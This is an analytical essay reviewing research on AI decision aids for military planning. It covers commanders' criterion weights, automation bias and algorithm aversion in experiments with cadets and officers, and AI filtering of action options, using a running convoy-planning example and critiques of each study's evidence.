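Swing is the only one of these methods whose question states the range of results, which limits how far each criterion can move the score. The convoys' timeliness ratings run from 60 to 95, so with a weight of 0.5 they can move the score by at most 17.5 points. Force preservation, with a weight of 0.3, runs from 40 to 90 and can move it by 15 points. Economy, with a weight of 0.2, runs from 30 to 95 and can move it by 13. A commander who gave timeliness half the weight may have meant it to matter much more than that. If the weights had referred to the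 ranges among these six plans, with the worst rating on each criterion counting as 0 and the best as 100, A would lead D by about 12 points instead of 2.

### The Finnish Air Force test

In *Communicating Commander's Intent in a Chain of Command With Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis*, Virtanen, Mansikka and colleagues (2026) tested whether weights help staff officers plan what their commander wants. A Finnish air commander normally writes a broad statement of intent, which an operations centre, a control centre and the fighter squadrons each interpret in turn. The researchers suspected that the meaning changes along the way, and that sending weights with the statement might preserve it.

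The test used two operations in which 16 fighters defended a target on the ground. The criteria were survival of the commander's own aircraft, destruction of enemy aircraft, and sparing use of missiles. The team produced 2,041 courses of action by combining different missile launch ranges, minimum distances from the enemy and spacings between groups of aircraft. Five air warfare experts supplied rules for ranking all the courses of action on each criterion, and the software turned the ranks into scores.

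Two officers whose duties included commanding air operations wrote their intent for each operation and set weights by all five methods. These are the weights they gave to the survival of their own aircraft:

| | Direct | Swing | SMART | SMARTER | AHP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commander A, operation 1 | 0.60 | 0.47 | 0.67 | 0.61 | 0.78 |
| Commander B, operation 1 | 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.79 | 0.61 | 0.73 |
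| Commander A, operation 2 | 0.65 | 0.53 | 0.63 | 0.61 | 0.72 |
| Commander B, operation 2 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.77 | 0.61 | 0.71 |

Both commanders found SMARTER the easiest method but knew that a ranking shows little about how much more one thing matters than another. They thought Direct and Swing described their intent best, and they did not find AHP practical. Virtanen and colleagues suspect that some of Commander B's more extreme weights came from mistakes in using SMART and AHP.

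Staff officers who do this work daily then planned each operation. One group had only the written intent, while another also had the weights and the software. Experienced controllers and flight leaders carried out the plans in a combat simulator against 24 enemy aircraft, which followed fixed rules but reacted to their moves. The commanders then watched recordings of both versions, without knowing which was which, and rated from 1 to 5 how well each had followed their intent.

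| Operation | Planning | Enemy aircraft lost | Own aircraft lost | Missiles used | Commander's rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commander A, operation 1 | Words only | 8 | 2 | 13 | 2 |
| | With weights | 24 | 1 | 28 | 4 |
| Commander B, operation 1 | Words only | 21 | 2 | 38 | 3 |
| | With weights | 12 | 0 | 18 | 5 |
| Commander A, operation 2 | Words only | 24 | 3 | 36 | 2 |
| | With weights | 12 | 0 | 18 | 4 |
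| Commander B, operation 2 | Words only | 7 | 1 | 18 | 2 |
| | With weights | 12 | 0 | 18 | 5 |

The commanders preferred the weighted plan every time, by two or three points. All eight plans protected the target, and each kind destroyed 60 enemy aircraft in total. The weighted plans lost one aircraft instead of eight and used 82 missiles instead of 105. That fits both commanders' request to put survival first.

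This result from real officers is encouraging, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the weights. The officers who had the weights also had software that scored 2,041 plans, which might have helped with any sensible weights. A fairer test would give everyone the software and only half of them the commander's weights. Three of the four weighted plans had identical results, so they may have been nearly the same plan, in which case the table contains less evidence than it appears to. The commanders also saw the losses before they gave their ratings, and almost any commander would be happier with a battle in which nobody on their own side was shot down.

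When Commander B explained his judgements of the recordings, he stressed shooting down the enemy and avoiding losses. Yet all five methods had given destroying enemy aircraft his lowest weight for both operations, below saving missiles. Either the weights had missed part of his intent, or he discovered what he wanted only when he saw the results.

Virtanen and colleagues warn against generalising from their study, which covered two commanders and one kind of operation, left out geography, and kept the enemy's strategy fixed. Their scores are built from ranks, like those in the US Army's ranking technique, so the weights can't be used to work out how many missiles an aircraft is worth.

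### Changing the goals during a mission

The Finnish commanders set their weights once. Clare, Cummings and colleagues, in *Operator Objective Function Guidance for a Real-Time Unmanned Vehicle Scheduling Algorithm* (2012), tested what happens when people can change the goals every few minutes. At MIT, 30 participants, only one of them with military experience, each supervised four simulated unmanned vehicles that searched for targets, tracked them and destroyed hostile ones when the rules allowed. A planning program assigned the tasks. Ten people used each version:

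- Fixed: the program's goals never changed.
- One goal: the operator chose which of five goals mattered most, such as covering the area, tracking targets or saving fuel.
- Several goals: the operator could switch on any combination of the five.

A goal that was switched on had a weight of 1, and nearly all the goals that were switched off had a weight of 0.05. The designers avoided sliders because people who adjust a number tend to stay too close to its starting value.

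Each person flew two 20-minute missions, one of which brought new orders every five minutes. Control over the goals made no significant difference to the area covered, the targets found and tracked, or the hostile targets destroyed. It also didn't make people busier, judging by their own reports and the time they spent on tasks. At some points in the mission with changing orders, people who could set several goals answered messages faster than those with fixed goals, which suggests they had spare attention. They also answered more questions about the mission correctly.

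When the orders were to find new targets, people using the version with one goal found more in the first five minutes than anyone else. But they changed the goal 28 times per mission on average, or about every 42 seconds, compared with 12 times for people who could combine goals. Three of them also destroyed a hostile target when the orders forbade it, which nobody in the other groups did. This could be due to chance, since all three would come from the same group about 9% of the time if the version made no difference. Still, a control that lets people set only one goal at a time may lead them to forget the others.

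People who could combine goals rated their own performance and confidence highest, although they did no better on the mission as a whole. Control over the goals may therefore make a commander more confident than the results justify. It also didn't make the program easy to understand. One participant who could combine goals wrote, "I felt like I had to trick it into doing things."

The planner also let an operator fix part of a plan in place by dragging an unassigned task into the schedule. It would then try to build a new schedule around that task. The screen showed the current schedule, the planner's proposal and the operator's version side by side, so the operator could see what else had changed before accepting it.

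Clare and colleagues review an earlier study in which six people planned drone missions. The participants' plans did best on target value and mission time when they couldn't change the weights, which seems to count against adjustable weights. But they said they had also considered other things, including how much risk they were willing to accept, and plans that account for a third criterion will score lower on a test that measures only two. The participants gave their highest rating to the version with the most control.

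### Learning the weights from choices

Software can also work out the weights from a commander's choices between plans. If a commander prefers D to A and the weight on economy is 0.2, the weight on force preservation must be at least 0.34. Choosing D over the airlift (F) reveals much less, because D beats F whenever the weight on force preservation is above about 0.17. A good program would therefore show the commander pairs of closely matched plans first.

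*Rethinking Opinion Measurement Interfaces for Human-in-the-Loop Optimization* (Ou, Mayer and colleagues, 2026; written in 2022) compared six ways of asking such questions. The 360 online participants guided a program towards a better text summary or better colours in a photo by judging its suggestions over 4 to 20 rounds. Some rated one suggestion at a time, some chose between two, and the rest rated or ranked every item in a list. One version of the list combined rating and ranking, so people could place items at the same level or leave gaps to show how much better one was.

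People who rated one suggestion at a time needed more rounds than those who chose between two. Lists took longer per round than pairs but gave the program more information. Ou and colleagues recommend pairs when speed matters most, and the ranked list with gaps when the program can ask only a few questions.

Their case for that list is weaker than they suggest. They report that it beat the other ranking methods on both tasks, judged by the program's estimates of how much people liked its suggestions. Their statistics support this for the photos. For the summaries, the list was not significantly better than the other two ranked lists, and it appears to have done worse than pairs. Most differences in satisfaction between the lists and the pairs were also too small to rule out chance.

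A photo takes a second or two to judge, but a battle plan can take minutes, so a commander will not do 20 rounds in the middle of an operation. A few comparisons beforehand, using invented missions, would be more realistic. The participants could also answer "I don't know". A commander should have the same option, because a forced guess would still change the weights.

Hung, Hare and colleagues (2022), in *Final Report of DEVCOM ARL Director's Future Ventures (FY21)*, a US Army research report, want aids to learn from commanders' decisions as they make them, without asking any questions. The top-K recommender's feedback measure partly works this way. However, the software could learn the wrong lesson. A commander might choose the south track because a trusted officer has just driven it. A program that uses only three criteria would infer that the commander cares more about losses, and might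 favour slow, safe plans for the next mission, when the base is nearly out of ammunition. The program should show any weights it has inferred and wait for approval before using them.

### False precision and favoured plans

Nobody's intent is as exact as a weight of 0.34 suggests. *The End of Reward Engineering* (2026) argues that turning human intent into a number is "inherently lossy" and that people should state goals for machines in ordinary language. The Finnish data support the first claim. For the same operation, Commander B's weight on survival ranged from 0.45 to 0.77 depending on how the researchers asked.

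Yet in that case the differences hardly mattered. All five sets of weights gave the same top plan, in which every group of aircraft fired from long range, and the same four runners-up in varying order. In the convoy example, though, a change of 0.04 is enough to replace the top plan, and Commander B's answers were spread over a range eight times as wide. So imprecise weights are good enough when the switching point is far away, but useless for choosing between A and D. A display can show which case applies by ranking the plans with every set of weights the commander finds plausible and marking each plan that comes first at least once.

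Two staffs can interpret even ordinary language differently, such as "avoid unnecessary losses". The Finnish officers received the words and the numbers together, so they could use each to correct the other. If speed is vital in the statement but timeliness has a weight of only 0.2, someone should ask the commander which is right.

The other objection is that people can adjust the weights until their favourite plan wins. In the convoy example, an officer who wants the river crossing needs only to move 0.08 from timeliness to economy, which gives E 75.8 points and A 75.4. Making the airlift win takes a much more obvious change, such as weighting timeliness at 0.9 and the other two at 0.05 each. The easiest plans to promote are therefore those that score almost as well as the leader, where choosing the wrong plan loses the fewest points in the model. But the officer can then present a personal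 preference as the result of a calculation, and the commander may stop asking about it.

Setting the weights before anyone sees the plans would make this harder. The commander would still need to know the range of outcomes, such as the earliest and latest arrival and the fewest and most trucks lost, but the display can show these without showing which plan each figure comes from.

Locking the weights after that would be too restrictive, because Commander B may have learned what he wanted by watching the battle, and a commander who sees that a four-hour delay would save three trucks may reasonably change their mind. The software could instead keep the original weights beside the new ones, along with who changed them and why. If an entry read "economy raised by 0.08, river crossing now first, no reason given", the commander would know whom to ask.

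## Do officers follow machine advice too readily, or too little?

An officer can misuse machine advice in two ways. Automation bias is following the advice when other evidence shows that it is wrong, such as sending trucks up the road the aid ranks first despite a fresh report of mines there. Algorithm aversion is rejecting advice when following it would have given a better result, such as ignoring a correct warning that a bridge is down.

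Following machine advice too readily and following it too little have both contributed to deaths. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) describes two accidents with Patriot air defence missiles in 2003 that killed three people. The automated system made identification errors, and the crews' established practice was to leave it on its automatic settings. The opposite error occurred in 1988, when the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner. According to *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew overrode it under extreme stress.

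Legal and ethical writers worry mainly about automation bias, and often assume that officers will approve whatever a machine recommends. Three recent experiments with soldiers and cadets give little support to that assumption. But their tasks were much simpler than choosing a plan, and only one gives a usable measure of how often people followed wrong advice.

### A little knowledge of AI

Horowitz and Kahn surveyed 9,000 adults in nine countries. Respondents learned to tell friendly aircraft from enemy ones by their shape, then had 7 or 10 seconds to identify each of ten aircraft. After most answers, they received a second identification from an "AI algorithm" or a "human analyst" and could then change their answer. The researchers decided at random whether this advice was right. They also described the adviser either as extensively tested and trained or as still being tested.

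People with the least knowledge and experience of AI had an estimated 20% chance of changing their answer after AI advice. That chance peaked at 25% for people with somewhat more, then fell to 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn argue that this is because complete beginners distrust AI, people who know a little overestimate it, and people who know a lot understand its limits.

The curve shows how often people changed their answers, but not how often they should have. Experienced people may have rejected more good advice as well as more bad advice. There is also little data at the top of the scale, because only 25 respondents answered both questions about AI correctly. In addition, the researchers fitted a type of curve that can bend only once.

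Other factors had small effects in the expected direction. People changed their answers about 3 percentage points more often when the pictures were harder, and about 2 points more often when the researchers described the AI as well tested. People who had done well during practice changed their answers less.

### The West Point cadets

In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. To look for automation bias, they used only the easier pictures, for which people could check the AI's answer against a guide.

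| | Public | Cadets |
|---|---|---|
| Trials with AI advice | 1,592 | 516 |
| Switched to wrong advice | 143 (9.0%) | 20 (3.9%) |
| Didn't switch to right advice | 718 (45.1%) | 229 (44.4%) |

These percentages are shares of all trials, but the advice was wrong in only about half of them. In those trials, about 18% of the public's answers and 8% of the cadets' followed the wrong advice. Kahn and colleagues' statistical model, which covers only those trials, gives almost the same figures.

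The researchers interpret the bottom row as algorithm aversion, and conclude that it was equally common in both groups and much more common than automation bias. This is doubtful, because if the advice was right in half of the trials, both groups would have to have rejected right advice about 90% of the time. More likely, the row includes people whose first answer was already right and who had no reason to switch. The number of trials supports this explanation. With five easier pictures per cadet and AI advice on four-ninths of them, 236 cadets would produce about 524 trials. The table has 516, so the researchers can't have removed the many trials in which the advice agreed with the cadet.

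The finding that cadets resisted wrong advice better than the public is more convincing, though the cause is unclear. The cadets identified 77% of the practice aircraft correctly, while the public identified 52%, barely better than chance. Someone who can't tell the aircraft apart has a good reason to accept advice, so some of the public's errors were probably not automation bias. The difference in resistance remained after Kahn and colleagues adjusted for practice scores, but five practice pictures measure skill only roughly.

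Training may also have helped, since West Point teaches all its cadets about AI. The cadets were also more sceptical, with more disagreeing than agreeing that AI is more accurate than humans, whereas the public leaned the other way. But the cadets were volunteers from one American academy, and the public sample came from nine countries and answered in 2022, before most people had used a chatbot. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that they can't prove that training made the difference. Horowitz also told Defense One (*West Pointers can be trained to better evaluate, appreciate AI, study finds*) that the cadets' training is probably not typical of the military today.

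The cadets also responded to how the researchers described the adviser. They switched in 8.5% of trials when it was "extensively" tested and 4.6% when it was still undergoing testing, while the public switched at nearly the same rate in both cases (11.7% and 11.4%). Kahn and colleagues see the cadets' response as a sign of good judgment, and in real life it would be. In the experiment, however, the description was unrelated to whether the advice was right. One reassuring sentence nearly doubled the cadets' switching, so a planning aid should include such a sentence only if the testing covered missions like the one at hand.

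### The Israeli officers' approvals

The largest of the three studies is *Black Box Warfare* (2026), by Yahli Shereshevsky, Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross, in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution*. They rebuilt the interface of an AI system used in military targeting and tested it in two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel. In the abstract, reproduced in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026), they report "strong evidence of algorithmic aversion", especially when a strike was likely to cause high collateral damage.

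*The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (Shereshevsky, 2026) describes a study in which participants were more willing to approve a strike when the intelligence came from human officers than when it came from an AI system. The difference disappeared when participants received more detailed information. The researchers found no automation bias, although Shereshevsky cautions that this is a single study with clear limitations.

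The result is good evidence that military personnel don't automatically defer to a machine. It is weaker evidence of algorithm aversion, which, as used here, requires that following the advice would have been better. The abstract and Shereshevsky's account report how often people approved strikes, but not how often they were right to. Someone who wants more evidence before risking civilian lives on a machine's advice may be avoiding mistakes. People can also approve fewer strikes with AI intelligence than with human intelligence and still approve too many bad ones.

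Approval was also higher among men, political conservatives and people who felt more vengeful towards the enemy, according to a reader's comment on Schneier on Security about the article's tables. These traits don't make a recommendation more likely to be correct.

An experiment that tests individuals outside their chain of command also can't show how orders affect their decisions. The same page quotes the article's passage on Lavender, an Israeli system that identified suspected fighters in Gaza. The passage cites reports that operators approved some of its targets in as little as 20 seconds. Kahn and colleagues think that early reports of decisions made in seconds were probably wrong, and that the use of Lavender reflected the confidence levels commanders had chosen to accept. If a commander orders staff to accept every target above a certain confidence level, a quick approval may be obedience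 rather than automation bias.

### More reliance or better reliance?

The Israeli finding about explanations is the most relevant to display design. According to the abstract, explanations reduced aversion and encouraged "more thoughtful evaluations". Whether they also improved decisions depends on which recommendations people became more willing to accept.

Suppose an aid makes 100 recommendations, of which 70 are right and 30 are wrong. Here is how officers might respond without an explanation and with two different ones:

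| | Right ones accepted | Wrong ones accepted | Total accepted | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 42 | 6 | 48 | 66 |
| Lists the evidence for and against | 56 | 8 | 64 | 78 |
| Lists only the evidence in favour | 49 | 15 | 64 | 64 |

A correct decision means accepting a right recommendation or rejecting a wrong one. Both explanations raise acceptance from 48 to 64, but the balanced explanation adds 12 correct decisions, while the one-sided explanation reduces them by 2. A study that counted only approvals would not show this difference.

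The two kinds of error may also differ in how much harm they do. Let k be the harm from accepting a wrong recommendation divided by the harm from rejecting a right one. An explanation is then worthwhile if:

extra right ones accepted > k × extra wrong ones accepted

The balanced explanation adds 14 right acceptances and 2 wrong ones, so it helps as long as a wrong acceptance is less than 7 times as harmful as a wrong rejection. For a supply convoy, the two errors might be about equally harmful, because rejecting a good plan could leave the base without ammunition. For a strike near a crowded building, a wrong acceptance could be far more than 7 times as harmful, since the military can often postpone a strike but can't undo one.

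The Israeli result doesn't show which kind of explanation the participants received, because the gap between intelligence from AI and from humans could close if people accepted more good recommendations from the AI, more bad ones, or fewer recommendations from humans. The experiments also seem to differ in more than their participants. The reader on Schneier on Security's page says the second experiment's strike scenarios included three points of source data. If this detail varied only between experiments, differences between the participants could explain part of its apparent effect.

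The research on vehicle choices suggested that explanations can do more to help people accept correct advice than reject incorrect advice. A useful next experiment on targeting would therefore include some recommendations that the source data contradict. If explanations led officers to reject more of those recommendations and accept more of the others, reliance would have improved.

### Labels that changed nothing

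An Australian experiment found neither automation bias nor any benefit from AI. For *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues had 81 officer cadets play the gunner of a remote weapon protecting soldiers on a reconnaissance mission. Each cadet watched 12 clips of about 20 seconds, in which a stranger appeared with a weapon, a camera or a phone. The cadets could shoot by clicking the mouse, but their orders required them to positively identify hostile intent first.

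Some clips had no labels. Others had boxes and labels that imitated object-recognition software, and some of the labels were wrong. The labels made no statistically significant difference to whether cadets made the right decision. Dobos and colleagues suggest that the cadets trusted their own eyes, perhaps partly because the instructions had warned them that labels could be wrong.

The published estimates show that cadets could not always rely on their own eyes. If the estimates come from a standard logit model, which converts a sum of effects into a probability, cadets who watched the clearer version of clips showing a stranger leaving a cabin made the right decision about 93% of the time when the stranger had a rifle. When the stranger had a camera, they were right only about 29% of the time, which means they usually shot. Correct labels could have prevented many mistakes in these clips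 but had no detectable effect. In the other set, where a stranger walked past a friendly soldier, cadets were right about 95% of the time, so labels could have helped very little.

The experiment was too small to rule out a useful effect. Given the margin of error, correct labels could move the 29% for the stranger with a camera to anywhere between about 22% and 38%, and a change of that size would matter a great deal to that person.

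A label also gives less guidance than a recommendation. It can identify a camera, but the gunner still has to decide whether the person carrying it is hostile. The cadets may have believed the labels and shot anyway because of how the stranger moved.

### Why the results differ

The three experiments differed in what people had to decide, what the machine gave them and what the researchers compared:

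| | West Point | Israel | Australia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision | Friendly or enemy aircraft | Approve a strike or not | Shoot or hold fire |
| Machine's contribution | An identification | Target intelligence | Labels on a video |
| Main comparison | Cadets with the public | AI with human intelligence | Right, wrong and no labels |

Stakes probably explain some of the difference. West Point cadets switched almost as often for human advice (6.1%) as for AI advice (6.5%), but they were only identifying aircraft. The Israeli participants were deciding whether to approve an attack, and preferred human intelligence most strongly when the attack would endanger many civilians. In *AI, trust, and the war room*, Lushenko (2026) surveyed senior officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges and similarly found that they trusted AI more when its purpose was non-lethal and when humans kept some control.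 These officers are closer to real commanders than cadets are, but the survey measured their stated trust rather than how they used advice.

People also rely less on a machine when they can see the evidence themselves. The Australian cadets watched the stranger directly. The West Point cadets had examined the aircraft and committed to an answer before they saw any advice, which may have made them less willing to change it. The Israeli participants had to judge intelligence they had not collected themselves, so more source data gave them a basis for their own opinion.

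How each aid was introduced could matter as much as its design. The Australians were told that their labels might be wrong, while half of the advice at West Point came with a claim of extensive testing. Neither group used its aid long enough to learn how reliable it was.

That is a serious limitation, because automation bias may take time to develop. Kahn and colleagues cite a review which found that people make more of these errors with automation that is constantly accurate than with automation whose accuracy varies. At West Point, the advice was wrong half the time, and the survey took about 12 minutes. If 97% of a tool's plans were viable, as with the best tool in DASH-3, a staff officer who reviewed one plan a day would see a bad one about once a month, after weeks of finding nothing wrong. None of the three experiments tested anyone in that position.

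Relying almost completely on the machine is sometimes correct. In *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading*, Kahn (2025) gives the example of F/A-18 pilots, who keep their hands off the control stick during a catapult launch because manual corrections make a crash more likely. Engineers can test a launch computer on the same task thousands of times, but a planning aid faces a different enemy, route and deadline each time, so a good record on past missions is a weaker reason to trust it on the next.

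### From one target to six plans

None of these tasks closely resembles choosing between several plans. In each, participants chose between two answers about a single person, aircraft or target. The Israeli task comes closest, because approving a strike means weighing a military gain against harm to others, but participants didn't have to compare the strike with five alternatives.

A plan is also much harder to check than a picture. A West Point cadet could compare an aircraft's wings and tail with a guide in seconds, but a commander can't tell from the convoy chart whether the north road is mined or whether the aid has overrated the escort. Kahn and colleagues left the hardest pictures out of their test for automation bias because one feature was hidden and nobody could verify the advice. Choosing between convoys is more like judging those pictures. Since people in the larger survey changed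 their answers more often when the pictures were harder, commanders may rely on a planning aid more than these experiments suggest.

Errors are also harder to identify. If the aid ranks the north road (A) first and the commander takes the south track (D), that isn't necessarily algorithm aversion. D has about a 32% chance of being truly better, and the commander may have information the aid lacks. Similarly, people in the Air Force vehicle experiment chose the software's top-ranked option only 35% of the time, but this doesn't show that they relied on it too little.

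Some of the experimental findings probably carry over. Officers are likely to want more evidence when a plan endangers civilians, and a claim that the aid is well tested will probably influence them even if the claim is irrelevant to the mission. Detailed reasons may make them more willing to accept a plan. The experiments give much less guidance on whether officers would accept the right plan.

A headquarters could find out by planting known faults in its exercises. It might give officers several convoy plans, including some that are otherwise sound but cross a bridge listed as down in a report in the same folder. Accepting a faulty plan would be automation bias, and rejecting a sound one because of an imaginary fault would be algorithm aversion. Only half of the officers would see explanations.

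To detect a rise from 20% to 30% in how often officers accept faulty plans, the test would need about 300 decisions on faulty plans with each display, and more if each officer tended to respond the same way every time. The faults should also be rare, so that officers have time to get used to good advice. If one plan in ten were faulty, officers would have to judge about 3,000 plans with each display, so several headquarters would probably have to pool their results.

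## Who decides when the AI has already narrowed the choices?

The officers in those experiments could ignore the machine. Designers can also build an aid that removes options before the commander chooses, leaving only an action set, the subset of possible actions that the aid allows. In one large experiment, people did much better when their choices were restricted than when they could choose freely. But restricting choices can also remove the only plan that would have worked, and the commander may never learn that it existed.

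### A rule for removing options

Straitouri, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025), in *Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions*, start from the scores that an AI gives to every possible action. The software rescales them like the relative-value technique in a staff's matrix, but from 0 to 1:

rescaled score = (score − lowest score) ÷ (highest score − lowest score)

It then allows every action whose score is within a tolerance, ε (epsilon), of the best score and blocks the rest. With ε = 0.2, an action needs a rescaled score of at least 0.8. At ε = 1 the person can choose any action, and at ε = 0 only the AI's top-scoring action is allowed.

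The six convoy plans score between 65.5 and 77, a range of 11.5 points. The rule treats them like this:

| Option | Score | Rescaled score | Smallest ε that allows it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: north road | 77 | 1 | 0 |
| B: north road, an hour later | 76.6 | 0.97 | 0.03 |
| C: north road, different escort | 76.4 | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| D: south track by night | 75 | 0.83 | 0.17 |
| E: river crossing | 73 | 0.65 | 0.35 |
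| F: airlift | 65.5 | 0 | 1 |

A tolerance of 0.2 leaves options A to D, and 0.4 adds E. The airlift returns only at a tolerance of 1, when the rule no longer blocks anything. In the experiment, the best tolerance was about 0.1, which here would leave three versions of the north road.

The lowest-scoring option always gets 0, so every tolerance below 1 blocks it, even if it is nearly as good as the best. As in the staff's matrix, the result also depends on which other options are present. If the aircraft become unavailable and the airlift (F) drops out, E has the lowest score and the south track (D) falls from 0.83 to 0.5. A tolerance of 0.2 then blocks the south track, although nothing about it has changed. Adding a hopeless seventh plan with a score of 10 would raise the airlift to 0.83, so it would no longer be blocked. A tolerance in points, such as "within five points of the best", avoids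 this problem.

### Finding the tolerance by trial

The best tolerance depends on how people choose, so Straitouri and colleagues look for it by trial:

1. Split the range from 0 to 1 into two halves and have people do the task with ε set to the middle of each half, 0.25 and 0.75.
2. Drop any part of the range whose average result is far below the best.
3. Halve the remaining parts, test the middle of each with more trials, and repeat until the trials run out.

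This works only if similar tolerances give similar results. Otherwise, a test at a tolerance of 0.25 would be weak evidence about results at 0.2. But under the rule described so far, a small change in tolerance can change the result abruptly. For example, the south track switches from blocked to allowed at ε = 0.174.

To smooth out the jumps, the software adds a small random boost to every rescaled score except the best. With a boost of the size used in the experiment, the south track would be available about 2% of the time at ε = 0.15, 16% at 0.16, 70% at 0.17 and always at 0.18. The boost makes tuning easier but has no obvious use afterwards. A headquarters would probably want to switch it off, so that two commanders in the same situation get the same options.

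Straitouri and colleagues prove that the boost limits how fast average results can change with ε. In their experiment, though, this limit is far too loose to be useful, because it would allow a change of 0.01 in ε to alter the result by more than the whole range of possible results. They therefore assumed a much stricter limit and ran the search with that.

The search also needs many trials. One run shown by Straitouri and colleagues was allowed 30,000 trials, nearly twice the number of games people had played, and drew its results from the recorded games. A headquarters can't run thousands of real missions to tune one number, so it would have to use exercises or simulated officers, much as the researchers used simulated players to choose which tolerances to test.

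### The wildfire game

In the experiment, 1,600 people each played ten online games in which they fought a fire on a map of 100 forest squares. Each turn, the fire spread at random to neighbouring squares, more easily to those with more trees, and the player put out one burning square. Any other burning square went out by itself after three turns. Players aimed to save as much forest as possible, and the top tenth earned double pay.

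The AI had trained on 150,000 games. Burning squares outside the action set looked faded, so players could see them but not choose them.

At the best tolerance, players did 29.65% better than people who chose freely and 2.31% better than the AI alone. The measure is close to the number of squares lost, so these players lost roughly 30% less forest than people who chose freely. By the same figures, the AI alone lost about 28% less, so most of the benefit came from stopping people from making moves that the AI rated badly.

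The improvement over the AI is small. If the AI lost 40 squares in a game, 2.31% would be about one square. The improvement may also be slightly overstated, because Straitouri and colleagues chose the best tolerance after seeing the results for all of them, and its result was probably due partly to luck. They report a p-value of 0.01 for tolerances from 0.08 to 0.12, but they don't describe any correction for choosing the tolerance this way. A new set of games at ε = 0.1 would be a fairer test.

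In principle, the best tolerance can't do worse on average than the person or the AI alone, because the range includes settings that leave the decision entirely to one or the other. But that holds only for situations like those used to tune the tolerance. The rule also applies one tolerance to every situation, however unusual.

More importantly for a commander, the AI and the players saw the same map. Straitouri and colleagues justify keeping a person involved partly because people know things that are hard to turn into data, such as what a patient has told a doctor, but none of the players had that kind of knowledge. The experiment shows that people can improve slightly on an AI by choosing among the moves it ranks highest. It doesn't test what happens when someone has a good reason to choose a move that the AI has blocked. In a useful follow-up, researchers could tell some players about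 a village hidden behind the trees.

### When the aid blocks the only plan that works

Suppose the garrison's commander radios that the base will fall before any convoy can arrive, so only aircraft would get there in time. Nobody has entered this in the aid, which still ranks the airlift last. The aid offers the commander using it four options when ε = 0.2 and five when ε = 0.4, all of which would reach the base too late.

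Tuning the tolerance for the best average result doesn't prevent this. Suppose that narrowing the options gains 1 point in an ordinary mission but loses 65 points when the aid blocks the only workable plan. Narrowing still improves the average if fewer than about 1 in 66 missions are of the second kind. Tuning for the best average would then block the airlift, even though this will occasionally lose a base.

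A commander who sees an airlift faded on the screen can at least ask for it, but may not think of it if the aid deletes the option, particularly after spending ten minutes comparing road routes.

### The triage trap

Talbert (2026), a US Army Reserve officer and data scientist who supports US Special Operations Command, argues in *The Triage Trap* that hidden omissions are a different problem from automation bias and need different solutions. A person with automation bias gives too little weight to alternatives that are on the screen. In the triage trap, the software has already removed the alternatives, so the commander approves an option instead of choosing one.

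This is a strong argument because a person can't correct an omission that the display doesn't reveal. A sceptical commander looking at plans A to D may question the ambush estimate and switch from the north road to the south track, but the airlift will still be missing from the list. Better explanations of the four plans won't reveal it either, and the commander may spend any extra time comparing plans that are all too slow. Even a review after the mission could miss the problem, because the commander made a sensible choice from the list.

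An enemy can also exploit the filter. Rosen and Anderson-Samways warn that false sensor data could mislead AI decision support systems (*AI Decision Support Systems*, a policy memo from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy). For the convoy, a fake radar signal near the base might lower the airlift's score enough for the filter to remove it. The staff would find this harder to catch than a bad plan on the screen, because they would have nothing in front of them to question.

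Talbert describes a training exercise in which an AI system monitored a hotel's security cameras. Someone in a simple disguise left by a side exit with their head lowered. The system gave that camera a low priority because the behaviour didn't match the patterns it had learned. Another sensor later suggested that the person had left, and an analyst rewound the footage and recognised their uneven walk. The team caught the mistake because the footage still existed and the other sensor had given the analyst a reason to look at it.

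Talbert blames institutions more than software. If a unit rewards speed above everything else, its officers will treat checking as a delay and reassure one another by saying, "The AI already checked that." Oliverio (2026) reports in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* that witnesses at a September 2026 congressional hearing also warned that human approval may not be enough to ensure control.

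There is little evidence that software hides good options from commanders in practice. Talbert offers the hotel exercise as an illustration, not as proof, and describes the reports about Israel's Lavender system as politically contested. Talbert also acknowledges that the Patriot accidents don't fit the pattern, because the crews could see the conflicting evidence. None of this shows how often software hides a good option. But the shortage of known cases isn't very reassuring, because an unnoticed omission leaves no trace unless the software records it.

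### Staffs filter options too

One reply is that commanders have never seen every option. A staff usually presents about three plans and discards many others. Officers, like the intelligence analysts Hayes and colleagues observed, also overlook possibilities. Showing commanders every option would not help, because nobody can read 6,000 plans.

Narrowing the choices doesn't necessarily take the decision away from the commander, but a filter that the commander can't see or overrule is harder to defend. A commander can tell a staff in advance what kinds of plan to develop, and can ask at the briefing whether anyone considered, for example, flying supplies in. Somebody in the room will probably know. The commander can get that answer from an AI aid only if its designers made it keep the plans it discarded.

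The officer who took the garrison's call can also put the airlift back on the list without being asked, whereas the aid can do so only after someone enters a deadline. A staff that plans for several hours has time to receive such a call before it presents its options, but software that produces a list in seconds may finish before the news arrives.

A shared program can also spread one mistake to many headquarters. Ten staffs working separately are very unlikely to all overlook an airlift they need, but ten headquarters using the same program with the same settings could easily all miss it.

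Software can record every option it discards, and the reason, with almost no effort, while an officer may have forgotten an option or never thought of it. A well-designed aid could therefore give the commander a fuller account of what was left out than a staff could.

### What the rules cover

The main US policy on autonomous weapons is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It covers these weapons' autonomous and semi-autonomous functions and aims to make failures rarer and less harmful. Rosen and Anderson-Samways argue that it doesn't cover software that analyses intelligence, recommends targets or ranks courses of action. They say this software has escaped scrutiny because people assume that it preserves human judgment as long as a person gives the order.

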